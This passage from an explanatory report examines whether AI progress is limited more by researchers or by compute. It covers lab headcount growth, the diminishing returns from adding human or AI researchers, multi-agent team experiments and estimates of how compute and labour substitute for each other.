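Anthropic has since published better figures in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the final year of that period. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that staff rose from 85 to 300 during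 2023. From January 2023 to September 2026, Anthropic's staff grew 62-fold, or about 3× a year.

The filing also shows that the market-research estimates are not very accurate. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, of 701 Anthropic employees at the end of 2023 and 1,314 a year later. The first number is more than twice The Information's, and the second is 40% above the filing's. Because the first overestimate is larger, Revelio's numbers understate growth in 2024: they imply that staff grew 1.9×, when it actually more than tripled.

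OpenAI's headcount is even less certain. In Epoch AI's *AI companies* data, which come from company statements and news reports, OpenAI was growing 1.7× a year and would not reach 7,400 employees until 2027. The market-research estimate put it at that size in 2025. Mixing the two kinds of source gives a nonsensical growth rate. Dividing 7,400 by the 375 employees The Information reports for February 2023 would suggest that OpenAI had more than tripled every year.

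Even accurate headcounts are hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff and excludes part-time data contractors, who do a lot of the work on training data. OpenAI's count includes its sales and support staff, but Google DeepMind's may leave out the Google employees who do those jobs.

| What it counts | Latest figure | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
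| AI papers in English | 258,000 (2024) | 1.09× since 2013 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, 21 countries without China | 523,000 (2025) | – | Stanford HAI |
| AI projects on GitHub | 5.6 million (2025) | 1.24× in the last year | Stanford HAI |
| Google DeepMind staff | 6,700 (2025) | 1.4× | *Trends in economic inputs to AI* |
| OpenAI staff | 7,400 (2025) | 2× (1.7× on Epoch AI's data) | *Trends in economic inputs to AI* |
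| Anthropic staff | 5,300 (September 2026) | 2.7× in the last year | International Business Times UK |

### How many of them are researchers?

A growing share of new staff at these companies sell AI or help customers use it. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs the companies were advertising in early March by type. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, compared with 17% and 18% a year earlier.

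Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since one can lead to ten hires or none. But if hiring follows the same pattern as open roles, research teams are growing much more slowly than the companies around them. For example, if a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, grew to 2,700 and 12% of the new employees were researchers, it would have 604 researchers. Its research staff would have grown 1.5× while the company grew 2.7×.

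An even smaller group works on the core of training, such as choosing the model's design and running the largest training runs. Companies rarely say how many of these people they have. The essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* assumes a few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory, which is about as precise as public estimates get. There is no reliable growth rate for this group, even though it may matter most for software progress.

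The choice of count greatly affects r, the returns to research effort. Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers. Suppose software efficiency triples each year and people are the only input. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of about 13 if effort grows like the number of papers, 1.8 if it grows like the staff of the three laboratories, and 1 if it grows like Anthropic's staff. The value of 13 is implausible and mostly shows that paper counts miss most of the growth in effort. But Cunningham and colleagues assumed that laboratory staff were tripling every year, and their estimate could easily be too low if research staff were growing at half that pace.

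### Why a few researchers may matter most

All these counts weight researchers equally, although researchers differ in ways that matter, such as education. India has more AI authors and inventors than the United Kingdom, but only 19% of India's have PhDs, compared with 51% of the United Kingdom's. The United Kingdom therefore has nearly twice as many with PhDs, about 17,600 to India's 9,300. A PhD is also a crude measure of ability.

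A handful of people can also produce a large share of the progress, because anyone can easily reuse a good idea. Once a small team had invented the Transformer, every laboratory could build on it. Good judgement also becomes more valuable as researchers get more computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. A researcher whose choices made that compute 1% more productive would be worth about $400 million a year to the company.

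Pay offers in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence group, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the offers some researchers received as "difficult to refuse". Companies would be unlikely to compete this hard for individuals if they thought any well-trained engineer could do the same work.

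Economists often adjust for quality by weighting people by their pay. Bloom and colleagues did roughly this when they divided research spending by a typical wage. Suppose a laboratory pays 95 researchers $500,000 each and another five $20 million each. Each of the five counts as 40 ordinary researchers, so the adjusted workforce is 95 + 5 × 40, or 295. The five make up about two-thirds of that total. Hiring 100 more ordinary researchers would double the headcount but raise the adjusted workforce by only about a third.

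However, pay can change while ability stays the same. If a bidding war tripled the pay of the five stars, the adjusted workforce would rise from 295 to 695 without anyone doing better research. A larger compute budget has a similar effect because it makes the same researcher's judgement worth more.

Most of the money at a company like Anthropic is also in shares, whose value depends heavily on luck and timing. Staff could sell Anthropic shares for about $26 each in April 2026, and the company went public at $83 in November. *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on one by CNN, cites an estimate that about 600 employees then held more than $100 million each. The estimate comes from Hill.com, which tracks shareholdings in private companies. Its founder, Andrew Benson, said that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do much better than a senior one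 who joined in early 2026, so weighting staff by this wealth would mainly measure how early they joined.

Pay can also understate how productive people are. Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own approach. Someone who accepts less money in exchange looks less productive than they are. Others want to earn as much as possible now because they expect AI to automate more of their work, so current pay may partly reflect fear of earning less later.

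Very high pay is therefore decent evidence that companies think a few people matter enormously, but we can't infer from it how much more progress those people produce.

### Training new researchers takes years

Higher pay attracts more students, but training them takes years. In the United States, a computer science PhD usually takes about five or six years after an undergraduate degree. A student who started in autumn 2023, during the excitement over ChatGPT, would typically finish in 2028 or 2029. If frontier training compute kept growing 5× a year, it would grow more than 3,000-fold in five years.

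Building AI doesn't require a doctorate. In the United States, 42% of AI authors and inventors have one, while 34% have a master's degree as their highest qualification and 13% a bachelor's. Companies can also retrain software engineers and physicists much faster than universities can produce new researchers. Laboratories were probably hiring mostly from a large existing pool of skilled people, which may explain how they could double in size every year or so while the number of papers grew by less than a tenth.

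### Migration and movement between laboratories

Migration changes where researchers work but doesn't directly increase the world total. More AI authors and inventors have moved to the United States than have left it every year since 2020, but the net gain, measured as a 12-month average, fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, the country gained about 310 people in 2025, or 0.14% of the number already there. India had the largest net loss, at 17.

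Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The accompanying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall could come from more people leaving. Either way, the fall affects which country builds the most advanced AI more than it affects the number of people building it. It could still slow progress somewhat if researchers end up in places with fewer chips.

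Moves between laboratories even more clearly leave the number of people building AI unchanged. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic around the same time. Four co-founders left the startup Thinking Machines Lab within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

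Axios points out that this churn can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, and that companies repeatedly pay to recruit from the same small group. But departing researchers take ideas with them, which may help the field as a whole even when it hurts their old employer.

Hiring from outside AI increases the AI workforce, though not the world's supply of engineers. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, for example, but they count toward that increase only if they didn't work on AI before. Moves between laboratories don't change their combined headcount, but that figure doesn't distinguish newly trained people from those who used to work elsewhere.

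### Which has grown more, the workforce or compute?

Compute has grown more on nearly every measure. The table covers the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. The Anthropic row uses actual headcounts from the start and end of the period, and the other rows are calculated by assuming that each long-run trend held throughout.

| Input | Yearly growth | Doublings in 45 months | Total growth |
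|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1.09× | 0.5 | 1.4× |
| Google DeepMind staff | 1.4× | 1.8 | 3.5× |
| OpenAI staff | 1.7× to 2× | 2.9 to 3.8 | 7× to 13× |
| Anthropic staff | 3× | 6.0 | 62× |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 8.7 | 420× |

The table's figure for OpenAI may be too low, since the company more than doubled its staff in 2023 alone. But even at Anthropic, the fastest-growing of the three, staff grew much more slowly than training compute.

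Anthropic's spending shows the same pattern. Its yearly spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is 6.5 doublings. Its staff doubled about five times from mid-2023 to the middle of that quarter. Each dollar also bought more computing power, because chip performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic therefore had very roughly ten times as much compute per employee in that quarter as in 2023. Much of that compute serves customers instead of researchers, though many of the new employees serve customers too.

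The gap is smaller across the industry. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or 1.3 doublings a year, while the combined staff of the three laboratories has grown by about 0.9 doublings a year. Frontier training compute has grown faster than the computing power sold, partly because developers have used more chips for each run and made runs longer.

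The workforce can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. If Anthropic kept growing 2.7× a year, it would have more employees by the end of 2033 than the entire US tech industry has today (about 6.4 million). In the Jones equation, software progress stays steady only if research effort grows by the same percentage every year. As hiring slows, more of that growth would have to come from experiment compute or AI agents.

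## Do more researchers and engineers produce faster progress?

Doubling the number of researchers almost certainly speeds up research, but probably by much less than a factor of two. This shortfall is the parallelisation penalty, which λ represents in the Jones equation. Its size determines how much the laboratories have gained from rapid hiring and how much they could gain by adding thousands of AI systems.

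### How extra people help, and what gets in the way

A larger staff can divide the work, so one person cleans training data while another makes the chips run faster. It can also test more ideas. If one idea in 50 works and each researcher tests ten a year, five researchers find about one useful idea a year and 50 find about ten.

Adding researchers and engineers speeds progress less when they test the same ideas. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output. In research, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first team's discovery. Rival laboratories that keep their results secret probably duplicate a lot of each other's work.

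Some steps also have to happen in order. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to choose the next. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that people can do at the same time, and s is the number of workers. If p is 95%, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, and 100 workers are 16.8 times as fast. As Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, even an unlimited number of workers would be at most 20 times as fast. If p is 50%, they would be at most twice as fast.

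*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies this idea to research, arguing that a discovery can depend on a chain of insights that adding AI agents doesn't shorten. A counterargument is that larger teams are more useful than Amdahl's law suggests because they can take on larger problems. This is less relevant to how soon someone will solve one particular problem, such as building a superhuman machine.

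### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who would otherwise be finishing the job have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs of members. Metcalfe's law uses the same formula, but in a team each link adds work. A team of 10 has 45 possible links, and a team of 100 has 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

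Suppose every pair of people on a team has to talk for half an hour a week. In a team of 10, each person spends 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week talking. The team's total time left for work rises from 355 hours at 10 people to 610 at 20 and 820 at 40. Beyond about 40 people it falls, and in a team of 81 nobody has any time left to work.

Real organisations avoid this by not connecting everyone to everyone else. If 99 people report to one coordinator, the team needs only 99 links, although the coordinator may become a bottleneck. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible links, not the messages people send. Brooks was also writing about late projects, where the job is fixed and there is little time to train anyone. A laboratory with many separate research questions can absorb new people more easily.

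### Estimates of the penalty

The broadest estimate comes from economics. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of λ, which measures how strongly research resources affect the output of new knowledge. The average was about 0.2, so doubling the resources speeds up research by only about 15%.

The underlying results vary a lot, and there is some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured resources by labour and in those that used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect, so the true figure for researchers could be above 0.2. But studies that covered only rich countries tended to give lower estimates.

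*GATE* takes its λ of 0.4 for software from Erdil and colleagues' work on Stockfish. That work measures effort by the number of tests run, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of adding people. For the effect of spending more money, *GATE* uses a much lower value, 0.14, because it assumes that research labour grows much more slowly than the research budget. At that value, a tenfold increase in the budget makes research only 1.4 times as fast.

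The other common value of λ, 0.75, is an assumption that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* took from Bloom and colleagues. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 changed the paper's estimate of β for the US economy from 3.1 to 2.4. The ratio λ/β, r, stayed at about 0.3, so the same history fits either value of λ.

This is also why existing estimates for AI don't settle the question. Ho and Whitfill, for example, estimated r for language models partly by using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their estimate shows roughly how progress has kept up with growing effort over the years, but not what would happen if a laboratory suddenly doubled its staff. Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied".

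The table shows how much faster research would be with more researchers of the same quality.

| λ | Where it comes from | 2× researchers | 10× researchers | 1,000× researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average of economic studies | 1.15× | 1.6× | 4× |
| 0.4 | Stockfish | 1.3× | 2.5× | 16× |
| 0.75 | Assumption | 1.7× | 5.6× | 178× |
| 1 | No penalty | 2× | 10× | 1,000× |

Forecasters disagree about whether the lower values of λ are believable. If λ is 0.4, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. Some forecasters find this too pessimistic. But λ might be fairly high for small teams and lower for large ones, in which case a single value can't describe both.

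If research staff grew 1.8× a year, like the combined staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a year of hiring would make research about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75, 1.3 times as fast if λ is 0.4, and 1.1 times as fast if λ is 0.2. The rising difficulty of finding new ideas would offset some or all of that gain.

### More people now, or more years of work

A group of 100 researchers working for ten years and a group of 1,000 working for one year both put in 1,000 years of work. In the Jones equation, a group's effective research is R^λ multiplied by the number of years. With λ at 1, the two groups do the same amount. With λ at 0.4, the smaller group does about four times as much, and it would take nearly 32,000 researchers to match its ten years of work in one year.

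A field can therefore have a high r and a low λ. Such a field would turn decades of steadily growing effort into rapid progress but gain much less from a sudden influx of researchers. This matters for forecasts in which a laboratory adds a huge number of AI researchers within a few months.

### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Some forecasters rely on thought experiments because they lack good measurements. One such experiment compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour and time.

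| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading laboratory | Similar to a leading laboratory after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

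AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers each think 50 times as fast as a person. They each do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, but with no more compute than NormalCorp has.

The thought experiment's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match everything SlowCorp does in its week, because SlowCorp has so few people and so little time to think. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement in labour, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about 20 times.

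Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why adding labour would help so much less than losing it would hurt. Extra labour may stop being useful at some point, but it would be a coincidence if today's companies had just reached that point.

Critics raised several objections in the discussion that followed:

- **SlowCorp is badly adapted to its situation.** Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee. In a world where researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated much more of the work. SlowCorp would then do better, so the comparison would imply a smaller gain from adding labour.
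- **A week is too short for large training runs.** SlowCorp would struggle even with excellent staff, because engineers can't make a run 50 times as fast just by using 50 times as many chips. The author asks readers to ignore this and imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. One critic found it impossible to set the intuition aside.
- **AutomatedCorp would duplicate work.** A thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The critic who made this point thought a speedup of 10 times more likely than 20. The author replied that even with λ as low as 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase from faster thinking.

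Other critics argued that the number of large experiments a company can run is the real limit, which is a question about compute.

The thought experiment is more useful for thinking about automation than about hiring, because it changes speed, numbers and quality at once. Hiring more people incurs the parallelisation penalty, which faster thinking largely avoids because a faster researcher also finishes sequential steps sooner. With λ at 0.4, having five times the staff would make NormalCorp only 1.9 times as fast as SlowCorp, so most of the supposed gap must come from the differences in time and quality.

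### Do groups of AI agents face the same limits?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and need no training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies of a model as smart as Einstein might advance physics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

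Trammell suggests an experiment in which groups of different sizes work on the same task. Such experiments would be almost impossible with human staff but are practical with agents. Some studies divide a fixed amount of work or computing among more agents. Others give each new agent its own computing power, which is closer to what happens when a laboratory expands.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four agents that split a fixed computing budget. The teams were organised in four ways, and the study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent on each task.

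| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The effect averaged almost exactly zero (−0.3%) across all tasks and team structures. Financial analysis was easy to divide up. One agent could read the news while another read company filings, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft took a single agent three quick steps, but teams split this into pointless jobs, such as checking an inventory every agent could already see, and used up their computing budget on messages.

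Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the equation behind it explained 37% of the variation in results on new data. The two computing benchmarks, including the one on fixing software, used only 20 problems per combination.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found a larger loss in programming. It compared two agents that each added one feature to the same program with a single agent that added both. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as the single agent. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand, and in 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plans and the other had carried on as if it hadn't been told.

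In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of this fall was unavoidable, because more features had to work at once. But if features succeeded or failed independently, the rate would have fallen only to about 47% with four agents, so coordination probably got worse too.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how quickly teams of up to five agents completed programming projects with 20 parts each, varying how many parts depended on earlier ones. Teams gained the most speed when the parts were independent, as Amdahl's law predicts. Across all runs, the median team speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent when the researchers assigned the work in advance, but 0.88 times when the agents chose their own tasks. Agents who chose their own tasks often overwrote each other's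 files, and their teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

### Adding agents and computing power together

Larger groups do better when each new agent brings its own computing power. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild well-known programs from scratch without internet access. With no central coordinator, the agents claimed their own tasks and shared their code and findings. The table shows the share of tests the rebuilt programs passed.

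| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Going from one agent to 128 raised the share of pandoc tests passed by 17 percentage points, but going from 128 to 1,024 added only 4 more. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 30% of the tests after about 90, 60 and 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, a λ of about 0.4. The match with Stockfish may be a coincidence, because this is one program measured at half-hour intervals. Rebuilding an existing program is also probably easier to divide up than research.

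Agents in this study coordinated much better than those in *CooperBench*. They used a newer model, GPT-5.6, had better tools for sharing work, and worked on different tasks, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

How agents are grouped matters as well. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared agents working in teams with agents working separately, where only the best result counts. Twenty separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 did. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, each extra agent raised the score about twice as much in teams as it did separately. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either one big team or 100 separate agents.

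Wu and colleagues found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total token use rose with every agent added. Tokens per agent don't measure the speed or quality of the work, so this result doesn't show that eight is the ideal team size.

### Agents doing research

The few experiments on research tasks give mixed results. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three groups of agents working in parallel reached good results sooner than one group, but they cost about $280 instead of $92 and duplicated some experiments. *ENPIRE* (2026) found that larger teams of agents discovered a successful way to control a robot much sooner, but each agent had its own robot, so larger teams also had more equipment.

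In two studies, agents looked for better ways to train nanochat, a small language model. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one on this task, although they did better on the three others. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that agents did better in three teams, which worked on the model's design, training schedule and optimiser at the same time. It attributes the gain to exploring several directions at once. If that's right, extra agents help with this kind of research mainly when they work on different things.

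*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted an equation that closely matched the performance of research agents. The equation was built to have diminishing returns to both agents and time, so the close fit is weaker evidence of them than it seems.

The largest groups of agents haven't been compared well with smaller ones. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores kept rising as teams grew, with diminishing returns. OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed.

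## Is computing power or researchers' time the tighter limit?

Researchers, whether human or AI, need computers to test their ideas. Adding thousands of AI agents to a laboratory could speed up progress a great deal if researchers' time is the tighter limit, but if computing power for experiments is the tighter limit, the agents will mostly lengthen the queue for the same chips.

For small changes, laboratories' budgets give a rough answer. A laboratory that spends its money well shifts it between staff and compute until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress either way. Each input's share of the budget is then proportional to the progress gained from 1% more of it. Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning, and cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, 1% more compute would have added about twice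 as much progress as 1% more staff, so compute was the tighter limit. But this method can't be used to predict what would happen if a laboratory got 1,000 times as many researchers and no extra chips.

### How fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula for large changes like this. Let C be experiment compute (not the capability score from earlier) and L be research labour, with both set to 1 at today's level. Then:

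speed of progress = [α·C^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α is the weight on compute, which at today's levels equals compute's share of a well-spent budget. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, like diggers and people with spades: enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, like taxis and drivers: without more taxis, extra drivers eventually have nothing to do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1−ρ), so it is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

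Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed of progress approaches α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, that limit is 0.5^(−2.5), so even an unlimited number of researchers would make progress only about 5.7 times as fast.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
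| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this formula to set out the argument that compute will hold back AI research. The value of −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing, which Epoch AI had cited as an example. Davidson says economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2× to 100×.

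The ceiling also depends on α, which Davidson assumes is 0.5. If compute takes up two-thirds of the budget instead, the ceiling falls from 5.7× to 2.8× when ρ is −0.4, and from 32× to 7.6× when ρ is −0.2.

### Estimating σ from wages and compute prices

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data on four AI laboratories, OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

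Their method relies on how laboratories respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use ten times as much compute per employee, and the share of its budget that goes to compute won't change. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 3.2 times as much, so that share will fall. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as much. The equation is:

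ln(C/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here C and L are the actual quantities of research compute and staff. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes and that holding one fixed puts no ceiling on research output.

But researchers may need to run experiments close in size to the models they want to improve, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version of their analysis that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment at 1% of frontier scale costs ten times as much as before.

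This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, laboratories need staff and experiments in fixed proportions, so adding staff without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The two versions give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When firms buy much more of an input as it gets cheaper, that suggests it can replace other inputs, but when they keep buying it as it gets more expensive, that suggests other inputs can't replace it.

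| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is the only value in its column below 1. It would make compute and labour weak complements, with a ceiling of roughly 300×, although the margin of error includes 1.

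All these estimates rest on fewer than 30 data points, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data on research compute are worse. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

This is a particular problem for the second version. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, so a constant ratio means this number never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

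It is unclear what the reported ratio means, and Epoch AI says the same of the underlying figures, $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. That would make the ratio of other research to final training 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. An error of the same size every year wouldn't change σ, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the ratio has been stable.

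In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings "inconclusive". They suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI has since run a survey on similar trade-offs involving AI agents. Tadepalli still had to take a σ of 0.61 from *GATE*, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and left experiment compute out of the model.

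### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company. Each copy had the same skills as the original but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies.

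The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone and how long it would take to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress.

| Researcher | Past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for 3 years' worth, 2× to 2.5× for 10, 3× for 30 |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, perhaps far more | 20× for 60 years' worth |
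| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' worth, 2.5× to 3.3× for 10 |
| 5 | – | 3× for 3 years' worth, 5× to 10× for 10 |

Most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for compute. With α at 0.5 and ρ at 0, the constant-elasticity formula gives a 30× speedup for 900 times the labour. Everyone's estimate was lower. The interviewers summarise the answers as 2× to 20×, which corresponds to a ρ between about −1 and −0.07, a range nearly as wide as the one from other industries. Some of the shortfall from 30× may come from the parallelisation penalty, since the company has 30 times as many workers as well as faster ones.

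The researchers disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold, and their estimates of the gain from setting better priorities ranged from almost nothing to 100-fold. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so abundant labour would help most with those.

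Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. The interviewers think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents could do much research work, so the researchers had little experience to base their estimates on.

### Why compute might be a weaker limit

Davidson argues that estimates from the rest of the economy make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so predicting the effect of 1,000 times as much labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find new ways to use whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks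 instead of years, though they would still need some compute to check that the new methods worked.

The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for their skill. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that's right, adding better researchers could help even where adding more researchers of the same skill would not.

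Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. If ρ were −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software, so Davidson considers a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. This puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. However, this range rests on intuition about the ceiling rather than a measurement of ρ, and someone who thinks experiments are essential could accept a low ceiling.

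Davidson says the exact value of ρ within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, 1,000 times the labour already gives a speedup of 32× if ρ is 0 and only 10× if it is −0.2. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without any new hardware.

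### Do experiments have to be large?

Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

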